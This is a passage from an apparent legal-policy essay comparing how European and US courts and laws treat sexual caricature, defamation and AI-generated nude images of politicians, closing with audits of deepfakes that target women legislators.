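**The Vienna painting.** The European Court of Human Rights case *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007) arose from a 1998 exhibition for the centenary of the Secession, an artists' association in Vienna. Otto Mühl contributed *Apocalypse*, a painting four and a half metres wide that showed more than thirty people, many of them famous, in sexual positions. He painted the bodies but used enlarged newspaper photographs for the heads, some with black bars over the eyes. Walter Meischberger, a member of parliament for the right-wing Freedom Party, appeared in a group sex scene with the party's leader, Jörg Haider, two other party politicians and Mother Teresa.

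Shortly before the exhibition closed, a visitor threw red paint over the part of the canvas that showed Meischberger. Meischberger then sued under a section of the Austrian copyright act that lets people stop the display of their image if it harms their legitimate interests. The first court dismissed the claim. It thought the picture resembled a comic strip and that Mühl might have been retaliating against a party that had long attacked his work. The appeal court found that the scene was merely debasing and contained no satire or message. It banned the association from exhibiting the painting and awarded Meischberger 20,000 schillings, about €1,450.

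In Strasbourg, four of the seven judges found that the ban violated Article 10. They considered the picture a caricature because the painted bodies were unrealistic and nobody claimed it was meant to suggest reality. In their view, it concerned Meischberger's standing as a politician rather than his private life, and politicians have to tolerate more criticism than other people. They also noted that he was among the least known of the people shown, that the red paint had already covered his body, and that the ban had no limit in time or place.

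The three dissenting judges thought dignity should have decided the case. Loukis Loucaides saw no criticism in the painting and asked why it included Mother Teresa. Dean Spielmann and Sverre Erik Jebens accepted that it was satire but called it excessive, and they objected to the use of Meischberger's photograph without his consent. They quoted the legal scholar Eric Barendt, whose example resembles what is now called nudification. He argued that a magazine that used "a computerized image" to show a celebrity naked would be assaulting her dignity, even if the image was a parody.

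In September 2008 Tiago Patrício Monteiro Telo de Abreu, an opposition politician in the Portuguese town of Elvas, posted three cartoons on his blog from a local painter's series mocking the town's government. A white-haired donkey in a suit stood for the mayor. Beside him was a blonde sow with bare breasts, lace stockings, a suspender belt and high heels, surrounded by other naked pigs. The local court found that the sow represented Ms E.G., a councillor and the mayor's right-hand woman, and that the painter was calling her a prostitute and hinting at an affair. It convicted the blogger of aggravated defamation and fined him €1,800. The painter and the editor of the local newspaper received larger fines, and the three had to pay her €2,500 between them. The court accepted that pure political satire would have been lawful, but held that sexual insinuation went beyond satire.

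In *Patrício Monteiro Telo de Abreu c. Portugal* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation. It held that the Portuguese courts had taken the cartoons out of context, which was a running satire on a town council whose members all had to expect ridicule. It saw no hint of an affair, because the donkey and the sow never kissed, touched or communicated. The blogger's comments had praised the drawings and criticised the leadership without mentioning E.G., and he had taken the cartoons down as soon as he learned of her complaint. A criminal penalty for publishing them could deter other political satire.

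The judges agreed less than the vote suggests. The Court conceded that the cartoons repeated "regrettable" stereotypes about women in power, but answered that every pig was naked and that the mayor was drawn as a donkey. Gabriele Kucsko-Stadlmayer and Jolien Schukking voted with the majority because the sanction was criminal and the domestic courts had neglected the political context, yet they pointed out that E.G. was the only politician shown in a sexist way. They seem right, because drawing a pig in stockings and a suspender belt comments on a woman in a way that drawing it naked does not. Iulia Motoc, also concurring, described the cartoons as symbolic violence against women in politics. None of the three thought that the stereotype justified a criminal conviction here, but their opinions leave more room for a civil claim than the result implies.

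**The Strauss pigs.** Franz Josef Strauss, the conservative premier of Bavaria, fared better in the German courts. Rainer Hachfeld had drawn him for the magazine *konkret* as a pig copulating with another pig in judge's robes. The caption alluded to Tucholsky's essay by asking whether Hachfeld, too, was allowed to do what satire is allowed to do. Strauss demanded a prosecution. Hachfeld drew more pigs, with a caption asking the prosecutor which drawing was finally the right one. He also complained in a letter to the editors that Strauss would not let him stop drawing little pigs. A local court fined Hachfeld a hundred days' pay, a regional court acquitted him, and a higher court convicted him again.

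The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Strauß caricature-decision* (1987), from Germany's constitutional court, upheld the conviction. The court readily accepted that the drawings were art and refused to ask whether they were good art. It then applied a method that German judges had used since the days of the Reichsgericht, the country's former supreme court:

1. Strip off the satirical "dress" to find the core message.
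2. Ask whether the core message expresses contempt for the person.
3. Ask the same about the dress, but more leniently, since satire works by distortion.

The core message was that Strauss bent the courts to his purposes and took a bestial pleasure in it, and the copulation was the satirical form given to that message. The court reasoned that ordinary animal caricature exaggerates a person's features or habits, whereas these drawings gave Strauss the nature of a beast. Sexual conduct belongs to the most intimate part of human life, and showing it this way was meant to strip him of his human dignity. Because Article 1 of the German constitution makes dignity inviolable, the court held that once an attack reaches it, the attack can no longer be weighed against artistic freedom.

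### Why similar pictures fared differently

The Strauss drawings arguably had a clearer political point than the Vienna painting. The cartoonist accused a named politician of abusing a named institution, as Zapiro later did in his cartoon of Zuma and Lady Justice. He lost mainly because the German court treated dignity as an absolute limit, whereas the Strasbourg majority in the Vienna case weighed Meischberger's interests against the other interests at stake. An American court would have rejected Strauss's claim because nobody would have taken drawings of him as a copulating pig for statements of fact.

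Sexual content seems to matter more to German judges than the severity of the accusation. Three years before the pig ruling, the same court considered a street theatre performance that put Strauss on a float with prominent Nazis. According to Barendt, in another passage that the Strasbourg dissenters cite, the court held that artistic freedom should protect the performance unless there was evidence of very serious injury to his personality rights. For most politicians, being associated with Nazis would surely damage their reputation more than being drawn as a pig.

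The courts also differed over provocation. The Strasbourg majority accepted that Mühl could be responding to a party that had attacked him. The German court rejected a similar argument from Hachfeld because Strauss had never used comparable language about him. How far a picture singled someone out also mattered. Meischberger was one of more than thirty people shown, and the Strasbourg court saw E.G. as one member of a mocked council, while Hachfeld depicted Strauss repeatedly.

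The judges were also reviewing different things. The Strasbourg Court rules on what a state did to the speaker, so its finding that Portugal should not have convicted a blogger does not mean that E.G. suffered no wrong, and the Court might have accepted a smaller civil remedy. It is hard to say how the Court would rule on the Strauss conviction today. The reasoning in the Portuguese case counts against the conviction, but the vote in the Austrian case was four to three, and two of the dissenters cited the Strauss ruling with approval.

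Image generators weaken one of the majority's reasons in the Austrian case. *Apocalypse* joined real photographs of heads to crudely painted bodies, and the majority relied on those bodies to classify it as caricature. A face-swapping program also starts with a real photograph of a head, but it gives the head a matching body. If Mühl had produced a seamless photograph of the same scene, Meischberger could have argued that people might believe it, and that even those who didn't were seeing something that looked much more like his own naked body.

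On these precedents, Corvin's shoe picture would probably survive a legal challenge in all three systems if it is visibly a drawing. It humiliates her, but it does so to make an accusation about her dealings with the railway, and it is not sexual. The cartoon version of the bedroom picture, with the fare table pinned to the headboard, is safest in the United States, likely to survive in Strasbourg, and at real risk in Germany.

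### Extra protection for politicians and kings

The European Court of Human Rights holds that politicians must tolerate more criticism than other people, which is hard to reconcile with laws that punish insults to politicians more severely. Portugal's penal code, for example, raises the penalties for defamation by half when the victim holds municipal office, as E.G. did.

Section 188 of the German Criminal Code is the best-known European example. As it stood in early 2026, it allowed up to three years in prison for publicly insulting a politician, compared with two for an ordinary public insult. The insult must relate to the politician's position in public life and be capable of making their public work considerably harder. The section once covered only false or unproven factual allegations, but parliament extended it to plain insults in 2021. It protects politicians at every level, from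 the chancellor to village councillors.

A court revived the argument over the higher penalty for insulting politicians when it fined a Facebook user for calling Chancellor Friedrich Merz "Lügenfritz", roughly "lying Fritz". In June 2026 the justice ministers of the German states concluded that the higher penalty should no longer apply to top politicians, according to n-tv's *Justizminister wollen Paragrafen zu Politikerbeleidigungen eindampfen* (2026), though only the federal parliament can change the law. Koedel (2026), in *Justizminister wollen Paragraf zur Politikerbeleidigung einschränken*, reports that the ministers would keep it for local politicians. n-tv's *CDU und Grüne für Abschaffung der "Politikerbeleidigung"* (2026) reports that Merz's party (the CDU) and the Greens were open to abolishing the offence altogether, while the Social Democrats warned against doing so.

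Critics object that the law gives the most protection to the people with the most power to answer back. n-tv's *CDU-Fraktionsvize Krings* (2026) reports a proposal from Günter Krings, a senior CDU member of parliament, to punish insults to politicians like any other insult. Defenders reply that a campaign of abuse can drive people out of public life, which harms voters as well as the victim. That argument is much stronger for an unpaid councillor whose address is widely known than for a chancellor with bodyguards and a press office, so the ministers' compromise makes sense. But it would still conflict with the Strasbourg court's approach, because the Court expected E.G., who was also a local politician, to tolerate more than a private citizen.

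*Lèse-majesté* laws, which punish insults to a monarch, go further. Section 112 of Thailand's criminal code carries three to fifteen years in prison for each count of defaming, insulting or threatening the king, the queen, the heir or the regent. Anyone may file a complaint, and truth is no defence. In March 2023 a Bangkok court sentenced a man to three years, which it reduced to two, for selling a calendar with cartoons of yellow rubber ducks. Pro-democracy protesters had adopted the duck as a symbol, and the court found that the drawings mocked the king. In the 1830s, French authorities similarly prosecuted Philipon's newspapers over drawings of King Louis-Philippe as a pear.

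Supporters of section 112 argue that the king stands above politics, embodies the nation and can't defend himself in public as a politician would. Critics answer that citizens need to be able to criticise a monarch who has wealth, influence and an army's loyalty, and that vague offences with long sentences silence people who have broken no law. The Strasbourg Court sided with the critics in a similar European case, *Otegi Mondragon v. Spain* (2011), finding that Spain had violated Article 10 by convicting a Basque politician who had called the king the head of the torturers. Germany repealed its special offence of insulting foreign heads of state, with effect from 2018, after Erdoğan invoked it against Böhmermann's poem.

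For a company whose image generator works in Bangkok, Berlin and Boston, "whatever the law allows" is therefore a standard that varies by location, since the duck calendar can lead to a prison sentence in Bangkok but is innocuous in Boston.

### Who may be liable for a generated picture

The legal case is easiest to make against **the user**, who is often the hardest defendant to find. Someone who makes the envelope picture and keeps it on a laptop has published nothing. If they post it as news, they have published a statement they know to be false. Corvin would first have to identify the person behind the account.

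**The site that hosts the post** has strong protection in the United States, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act broadly protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. That protection is less certain if the site's own AI tool helped to make the picture. Volokh and Bambauer, in *Can AI Libel You?*, argue that Section 230 doesn't cover AI-generated content. Baughman takes the same view in *Defamation by chatbot*, but she has an interest in the question as a lawyer for the plaintiff in the Google case. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes a ruling in *Bouck* that let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. That ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the judge made no findings about what had happened.

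**The company that runs the model** has been the defendant in the best-known suits, all of which concern text. In 2023 the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. Walters wasn't a party to that lawsuit, as Lambert notes in *Defamation in the AI Age*. OpenAI argued that it hadn't published anything. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* (2024), OpenAI described ChatGPT as a "private drafting tool" whose users are responsible for what they create with it. The Georgia court let the case go ahead in January 2024 but ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have believed the output, partly because of ChatGPT's warnings. It also found that Walters had no evidence that anyone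 at OpenAI could have known the output would probably be false.

Google has so far had less success against Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist. Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbots produced false claims about him, including that he had committed rape and stalking and had taken part in the Capitol riot of January 2021. He complained publicly in 2023 and 2024, and wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. His suit covers 22 statements that he says the system produced after those letters. Adams refused to dismiss the suit on 24 July 2026.

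Her ruling is a weaker precedent than it sounds. At this stage, Delaware judges assume that a plaintiff's allegations are true and ask only whether his account is possible. Adams accepted as evidence, for now, the chatbot's own statements that it had told falsehoods about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately built in a bias against him. A chatbot that invents criminal records is not a reliable source on its own design, so those claims may be rejected on closer examination. Google had also agreed to assume, for the purposes of its motion, that AI output can be defamatory, so she didn't have to decide that. The ruling does establish that warnings to users don't automatically end such a case, and that ignoring specific complaints may help to prove actual malice.

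Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over an AI-written search summary falsely stating that the state's attorney general had sued the company, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*. If the courts treat the company as a private party, it won't have to prove actual malice. Starbuck also sued Meta but later dropped the case (Claims Journal, 2026). Satterfield's *When AI defames, is a human to blame?* (November 2026) highlights a University of Tennessee coach's suit over AI-generated content.

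These cases fit image generators only partly. Starbuck complains that the chatbot invented the lies and that its users might have believed them. The person who requests the envelope picture invents the lie and so isn't deceived by it. Nobody is misled when the provider delivers the picture, and the harm begins only when the user posts it. To hold the provider liable, Corvin would need to persuade a court that supplying the picture made the provider a participant in the later publication. She would have a better case if the user had asked only for a picture of her greeting the executive and the system had added the envelope on its own.

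Actual malice is another obstacle, because nobody at the provider looks at most of the pictures its system makes. A letter from Corvin's lawyer could help her overcome it, as Starbuck's letters may have helped him. If the letter identified the fake and the company kept producing versions of it, she could at least argue that particular employees knew. The developer of an open-weight model can receive the same letter, but it cannot control the copies already on other people's computers. In that case the user is the only realistic defendant, if Corvin can find them.

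## Sexual images and consent

If someone posted the picture of Edda Corvin naked in a hotel bed with "AI-generated" stamped across it, the stamp would probably defeat a defamation claim. But lawmakers in several countries have acted against pictures like this one for reasons that have little to do with reputation. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which bans certain AI systems that make such images, describes the images as "sexual violence and abuse against individuals, in particular women". On this view, the harm is the sexual use of a person without their consent, and it occurs whether or not anyone is fooled.

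### The argument from consent

Supporters of these laws seldom set out the reasoning step by step, but it goes roughly like this:

1. People are entitled to decide whether others may put them on sexual display.
2. A realistic sexual picture of an identifiable person puts that person on sexual display, even if software invented the body.
3. Viewers' knowledge that the picture is fake is no substitute for the person's consent.
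4. Holding public office is no substitute for it either.

If all four hold, anyone who circulates a realistic sexual picture of Corvin without her consent wrongs her, whatever the label says.

Hardly anyone disputes that people may control their own sexual display. It is less obvious that a synthetic picture displays *Corvin*, since the body in the bed isn't hers and the picture, unlike a stolen photograph, reveals nothing private about her. The best reply is that viewers look at it as a picture of Corvin, which is why the maker chose her face. Victims' accounts fit this reply. *How the AI Deepfake Boom is Outpacing Europe's Safeguards* (Ornelas, 2026) describes a journalist in Rio de Janeiro who was targeted with many fake nudes. When she steps into a lift full of men, she wonders whether they have seen the pictures, and telling them that the pictures are fake would not answer that question.

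Another objection is that people have sexual fantasies about politicians without asking, and few would say that this wrongs the politician. But a picture, unlike a fantasy, can reach Corvin's colleagues and children. That difference justifies a rule against sharing, but it is a weaker argument against someone who makes a picture, shows nobody and deletes it. A supporter of a wider rule can reply that every such file could easily be shared and that Corvin can't find out which files exist. This is a sensible reason for caution, though it doesn't show that the unshared picture has already wronged her.

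The claim about labels is the easiest to defend, because a label only informs the viewer, while consent has to come from the person in the picture and cover the particular use. AlgorithmWatch's *Addition to the AI Act* (2026), a campaign group's brief on the European ban, asks for consent that is free, informed, explicit and specific to the context. If Corvin had posed nude for a magazine at twenty, she would have agreed to those photographs, not to new ones made by a stranger.

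Voters need to argue about how politicians use power, so politicians have to tolerate more criticism than other people. That criticism can cover Corvin's fares, her honesty and perhaps her drinking, but not her body, because an election gives voters no say over it. Winning a seat doesn't give anyone permission to touch her, and it is hard to see why it should give anyone permission to generate a nude image of her.

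Supporters of the consent argument can accept the ruling that Jerry Falwell, a public figure, had to put up with a sexual parody in Hustler, because the joke was in words and showed no sexual image of him. Their argument is also much narrower than the Strauss ruling, in which German judges found that even a drawing of a politician as a pig could violate his dignity.

### Four harder pictures

A felt-tip sketch of Corvin with bare breasts expresses the artist's opinion of her but doesn't work as a view of her body, so the consent argument doesn't apply. The sketch may still be a misogynist insult, like the Portuguese sow in stockings. But realism comes in degrees, and a skilled erotic drawing might display her more effectively than a clumsy face swap. The argument depends on sexual display, and realism is only a rough proxy for it, though a court can judge realism by looking at the picture.

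The consent argument has little force against Otto Mühl's *Apocalypse*, because its bodies are so crudely painted. But a generator can also give Corvin an anatomically convincing body in the style of an oil painting. Viewers can see from the brushstrokes that the scene isn't a photograph, just as they can from a label. Anyone who thinks a label doesn't remove the wrong should think the brushstrokes help only slightly more. Exempting such a picture requires a further reason, such as the value of art or a reluctance to have police judging what hangs in galleries.

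*South Park*'s synthetic Donald Trump is an even better test of the consent argument, because the clip was lifelike, sexual in subject and plainly satire, and Trump didn't consent to it. Supporters of the argument must either condemn the clip or explain why it isn't sexual display. They have a fairly good explanation, since the penis has eyes and talks, and the clip is meant to make viewers laugh at a vain president rather than ogle him. But people who share fake nudes of women also say they are joking, so the exception has to depend on what the picture shows rather than on what its maker says about it.

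A picture of Corvin in swimwear is not necessarily sexual. A realistic image of her sunbathing while commuters stand on a frozen platform makes a point about her priorities, and newspapers print real beach photographs of ministers. But if someone replaces her suit with a string bikini in a photograph of her speaking in parliament, the edit has no obvious purpose except to sexualise her. Both pictures show the same garment, so a rule that depends on which body parts are visible will treat them alike, although the consent argument applies only to the second. Platforms can draw a finer distinction than criminal law does, and Meta, for example, has a separate rule on sexualised edits.

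Finally, suppose Corvin did sleep with the railway executive while she was awarding his company a contract. Journalists should report the affair, and a cartoonist may put the pair in bed with the contract between them. A realistic synthetic picture of the sex still adds nothing voters need. Someone invented it, so it isn't evidence of the affair, and it displays her body in a way the news story doesn't. The scandal makes her conduct a public matter, but she still hasn't consented to the picture.

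The scandal case would be harder if the picture were authentic, because real photographs can be evidence. In 2021 a Los Angeles judge dismissed former congresswoman Katie Hill's suit against the Daily Mail over intimate photographs, accepting that they bore on her fitness for office. That reasoning is debatable even for real photographs, since the newspaper could have described them in words, and it doesn't apply to synthetic ones.

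### What the laws prohibit

**United States.** Before the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, every state had some law against non-consensual intimate imagery, but many of these laws did not cover images made with software, according to *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). The Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, filled this gap with a federal crime that covers both authentic images and *digital forgeries*. A digital forgery is an intimate picture of an identifiable person that someone has made or altered with software or other technology, and that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual".

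*Intimate* has a fairly exact meaning. Willkie's *Congress Passes Take It Down Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the genitals, the pubic area, the anus, female nipples and sexually explicit conduct. Publishing a digital forgery of an adult online is a crime if the publisher does so knowingly and four conditions hold:

- The person did not consent to the publication.
- The person had not voluntarily exposed what is depicted in a public or commercial setting.
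- What is depicted is not a matter of public concern.
- The publisher intended harm, or the publication caused it.

The maximum sentence is two years, or 18 months for a threat to publish. Making and keeping the picture is not an offence under the Act.

Several of these terms will give courts trouble in political cases. Under the Act, harm includes damage to reputation. Satirists nearly always want to damage a politician's reputation, so the harm condition will hardly ever protect them. They would have to rely on the definition of a forgery or on the public-concern condition. In free-speech cases, the US Supreme Court treats speech as a matter of public concern if it relates to any political, social or other concern of the community. But the Act applies the phrase to "what is depicted". A publisher could defend a fake sex picture of Corvin by pointing to the real scandal if "what is depicted"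 means the affair, but not if it means her naked body. The consent argument favours the second reading, because otherwise a politician caught in an affair would lose protection against invented pictures of it.

It is also unclear whether a label takes an image outside the Act's definition. A defendant could argue that a picture stamped "AI-generated", viewed as a whole, is easy to distinguish from an authentic one. A prosecutor could answer that the definition concerns how the person looks, not the caption. The prosecutor's reading fits the Act's purpose better, but the defendant's is plausible, and courts usually resolve real doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

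The Act also requires websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host users' posts to take down an intimate picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the picture, and a short statement that the person believes in good faith that it was published without consent. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up the process, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements.

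The removal duty is broader than the crime. It applies to any "intimate visual depiction" published without consent, and the section that creates it does not mention public concern or realism. A photograph of *The Spear*, the painting of Jacob Zuma, could not be a digital forgery, because nobody would mistake it for an authentic picture of him. It is much less certain whether a platform would have to remove it on request.

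**European Union.** The EU's ban applies to AI systems rather than to individual pictures. It is part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits selling, supplying or using AI to make or alter "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in sexually explicit activity, without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent".

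A general-purpose image generator could produce such a picture by accident, so the regulation limits when its provider is at fault. Putting a system on the market breaks the ban in two situations:

1. The system's intended purpose is to make these images.
2. The images are a foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them and to correct misuse.

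Using a system breaks the ban only if the user intends to make the prohibited material. Even then, the Act's duties on users do not apply to individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Someone who makes a fake nude of Corvin at home for his own amusement is therefore mostly a matter for national criminal law. A separate 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise publishing sexually explicit fakes that are likely to cause serious harm.

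Under the preamble, a picture is "realistic" if it reproduces the person's face, voice or body in a credible, lifelike way, even if the setting is absurd. A lifelike picture of Corvin naked on the moon would still count. The ban does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, or partly nude pictures that leave the intimate parts covered. It probably does not cover the *South Park* clip either, because the penis in it talks.

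Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent online guide to the changes. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Those guidelines could usefully clarify how the ban applies to open-weight models. Switching off a downloaded generator's filter by changing one line of code hardly looks like a "significant technical modification", so if users can do this, the developer may have to show that it built safeguards into the model itself.

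**United Kingdom.** Sharing an intimate image of someone without consent has been an offence in England and Wales since January 2024, whether the image is real or only appears to be a photograph or film of that person. The maximum sentence is two years if the sharer wanted to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or acted for sexual gratification. Creating such a fake of an adult, or asking someone else to create it, has also been an offence since February 2026, even if nobody shares it. The creation offence goes further than the US Act and rests on the more contested part of the consent argument. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that newly enacted rules now require platforms to remove these images within 48 hours.

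Since October 2025 it has been a crime in Italy to spread AI-made or AI-altered images, videos or voices of someone without their consent if this causes them unjust harm. The penalty is one to five years in prison. The content need not be sexual, but it must be capable of deceiving people about whether it is genuine. The law therefore covers the envelope picture as well as the bedroom picture, and it protects Corvin less if the maker clearly labels the nude. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) criticises the law for depending on a complaint from the victim and for not covering the tools. However, an exception relevant to politicians lets prosecutors act without a complaint if the target is a public authority and the motive is the target's official functions.

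These differences affect pictures that politicians actually face:

| Law | How realistic the picture must be | Effect of a clear "fake" label | Underwear or swimwear |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal crime | A reasonable person couldn't tell it from an authentic picture | Disputed | Not covered |
| EU ban on systems | Face, voice or body looks credible and lifelike | None | Not covered if intimate parts stay hidden |
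| England and Wales | Appears to be a photograph or film | Probably none | Underwear covered, swimwear less clear |
| Italy | Could deceive people about whether it is genuine | Probably takes it outside the crime | Covered if deceptive and harmful |

None of the four laws names satire as an exception. Most satirical drawings are safe because they aren't realistic enough, but a satirist who wants to make a photorealistic nude has to rely on other provisions. In the United States that would be the public-concern condition. In England and Wales, a person who shares an image can plead a reasonable excuse, but not if the prosecution proves an intention to humiliate, which a satirist might find hard to deny. The EU ban protects satirists least, because it covers any convincing nude made without consent, even if it is satire.

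### Objections from free speech

When Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, critics said its language was too broad and could lead to censorship, according to Fortune's *Trump signs bipartisan Take It Down Act* (2025). The criticism is most convincing when applied to the duty to remove pictures within 48 hours of a request. With so little time, a cautious company will delete the picture, because it risks action by the regulator if it wrongly keeps an abusive one but faces no liability for deleting satire in good faith. The Act provides no penalty for a false request and no procedure for the person who posted the picture to object. Politicians can use the Act too, and Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he intended to.

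Defenders of the deadline reply that a fake nude can reach everyone Corvin knows within a day, so a three-week procedure would come too late to protect her. A request must also concern an intimate picture of the person who makes it, so she couldn't use the process against the wallet drawing without misdescribing it. Both sides have a point, and Congress could address both concerns by keeping the 48-hour deadline while adding a penalty for knowingly false requests and a right to have wrongly deleted pictures restored, neither of which would delay removal for an honest victim.

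A more basic objection is that these laws punish expression because of its content, and that sexual ridicule of the powerful has a long history. EU lawmakers answer in the regulation's preamble that the restriction is proportionate. It covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people, permits anything the person agrees to, and asks companies for reasonable safeguards rather than perfect ones. They could also point out that satirists lose little. Mühl, Murray and Zapiro said everything they wanted to say about politicians without a convincing fake photograph of anyone's genitals. Satirists do lose something, since realism was part of the joke in the *South Park* clip, but much less than they would if sexual caricature were banned altogether.

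Another concern is that companies will block more than the law requires. A provider that could be fined 7% of its turnover over a realistic nude, but faces no penalty for refusing a cartoon one, has a reason to block both. AlgorithmWatch, which supports the ban, wanted lawmakers to design it to spare legitimate uses. The final text excludes cartoonish bodies and covered ones, but these exclusions only limit what the authorities can punish and don't require any company to generate such images.

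Other critics doubt that a ban on tools addresses the right problem. Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* reports a debate in which Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the law, defended the ban by describing systems built to strip the clothes from photographs of real people at scale and for profit. That defence works well for apps that do nothing else, but less well for general image generators. General generators can do the same damage, though, as users of xAI's Grok showed when they digitally undressed people in huge numbers.

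### Who the targets are

The most thorough count of politicians on sexual deepfake sites is Shultz's *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, from the Berlin think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. It covered 5,872 sitting members of the lower or single chambers of all 27 EU countries' national parliaments. Between 16 and 20 July 2026, Shultz ran their names through custom Google searches of 160 websites known for deepfake pornography, "celebrity leaks" or covert photographs of women. Thirty-six of the sites produced results. Without downloading any of the images, he classified each result as a live fake, a page linking the politician to a nudification tool, or a search record of something that was no longer there.

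The searches found 138 women and nine men from 22 countries, or about one woman in fourteen and one man in five hundred. Shultz then controlled for the members' age, apparent migration background, seniority, political leaning and whether their country had a deepfake law, and estimated that women's odds of appearing were 33 times men's. The unadjusted gap is about as wide, so these other factors explain very little of it. Among women, ministers and party leaders were more likely to appear than their junior colleagues.

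Shultz also searched for 100 invented names to check that the method wasn't just picking up noise. Only seven returned results, and those happened to be the names of real adult performers. This is decent evidence that the sites feature particular people and don't return results for any name typed in.

But appearing in the audit doesn't mean that a fake nude is online. The researchers found live fake images or videos in only 38 cases, according to Rochel's *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes* (2026). Many of the other politicians appeared on what Shultz calls gateways, pages that show someone's biography and ordinary photographs next to a link to a nudification app. Tech Times UK's *Deepfake Porn Targets 138 EU Women Politicians* (2026) reports that some of these pages rated the women's bodies. A gateway encourages abuse and is arguably abusive in itself, but possibly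 nobody has used it to make an image. Eight of the nine men appeared only in leftover search records that led to no findable content.

The 33-fold figure is therefore less precise than it looks. It is based on nine men, so a few more or fewer would change it a lot. It also combines pornography that was still online with traces of pages that may never have contained any. The audit could also have missed a great deal, because it couldn't search private chats, sites the researchers didn't know about or pictures on people's own computers. Even so, the gap between women and men is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain it.

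A second audit gave similar results. In late September, Shultz and colleagues searched 200 sites for the 720 members of the European Parliament. They found results for 46 women, about one in six of the women members, and four men. Only eight of the women appeared in sexual images that were still online. For 37 members, at least one search result led to no content the researchers could find. They acknowledge that in some cases the content may never have existed because a site had used a politician's name only to attract visitors.

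These audits followed a study of the US Congress by the American Sunlight Project, a think tank that researches disinformation. The Markup's *1 in 6 Congresswomen Targeted by AI-Generated Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2024) reports that the group found more than 35,000 mentions on deepfake sites of non-consensual intimate imagery of 26 members, 25 of them women. The figure counts mentions, not separate pictures. Most of the imagery came down quickly after the researchers told the members about it. The American and European findings agree, which is encouraging, but they don't independently confirm each other because Shultz works with both organisations.

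This pattern supports the consent argument, though the argument's defenders rarely mention it. Nearly all the targets are women, even though men hold about two-thirds of the seats in the European sample. If sexual fakes were mainly a crude kind of political criticism, most of the targets should be men. The women also come from every part of the political spectrum, so the makers don't seem to be reacting to how the politicians voted.

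Shultz also found that politicians in countries with specific deepfake laws were no less exposed. He blames weak enforcement rather than the laws themselves. That may be right, but his comparison can't show it, because most of the laws are recent, the sites often operate from abroad, and a country where the problem is worse may be quicker to legislate. Seizing the sites had a more visible effect. Shortly before he published, Manhattan prosecutors seized eight of the sites he had searched, which ended the exposure of 19 members. But more than a month after the authorities seized another large site, Google's index still held 47 records from it.

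### Effects on candidates and voters

Cara Hunter was standing for re-election to the Northern Ireland Assembly in 2022 when a fake pornographic video of her began to spread on WhatsApp. According to her account, summarised by the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory, the video almost ended her career, and the app's encryption made it hard to fight. She narrowly kept her seat. Hunter has since campaigned for regulation. In an interview with The Decoder, she focused on deception, saying, "Without truth, democracy collapses."

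Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, had more power to answer back. In May 2026 she published a fake picture of herself in lingerie to confront critics who had taken it for real and told her she should be ashamed (The Sydney Morning Herald, *Italy’s Meloni Shares Deepfake Lingerie Photo to Denounce ‘Dangerous’ Political Trend*, 2026). She said that she could cope with such attacks but that many other people could not (Ivanov, *Deepfake Abuse*). Because the picture showed her in underwear, it would probably fall outside the legal definitions of both the American crime and the EU ban, although people believed it and used it to shame her.

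Some people were deceived in both cases, so neither isolates the harm of a sexual picture that everyone knows is fake. Neither case shows how such pictures affect votes, either. Hunter won narrowly, but the video could have lost her hundreds of votes, made no difference, or even gained her some sympathy. The European and American audits don't measure this effect because the researchers counted web pages and didn't survey voters. To measure it, researchers would have to describe such an attack to different groups of voters, clearly tell only some groups that the images are fake, and compare the groups' views of the candidate.

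There is somewhat better evidence about the politicians themselves, though most of it concerns online abuse in general. Shultz and colleagues cite research by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of digital violence, which found that 22% of the women in politics who had experienced such violence had considered leaving politics completely. This figure covers threats and insults as well as sexual fakes, and it doesn't show how many women actually left. It also leaves out women who never stood for office because they expected such abuse, and they may be the larger loss. In an open letter that Rochel quotes, 119 members of the European Parliament argue that every young woman thinking about a political career now has to reckon with such abuse.

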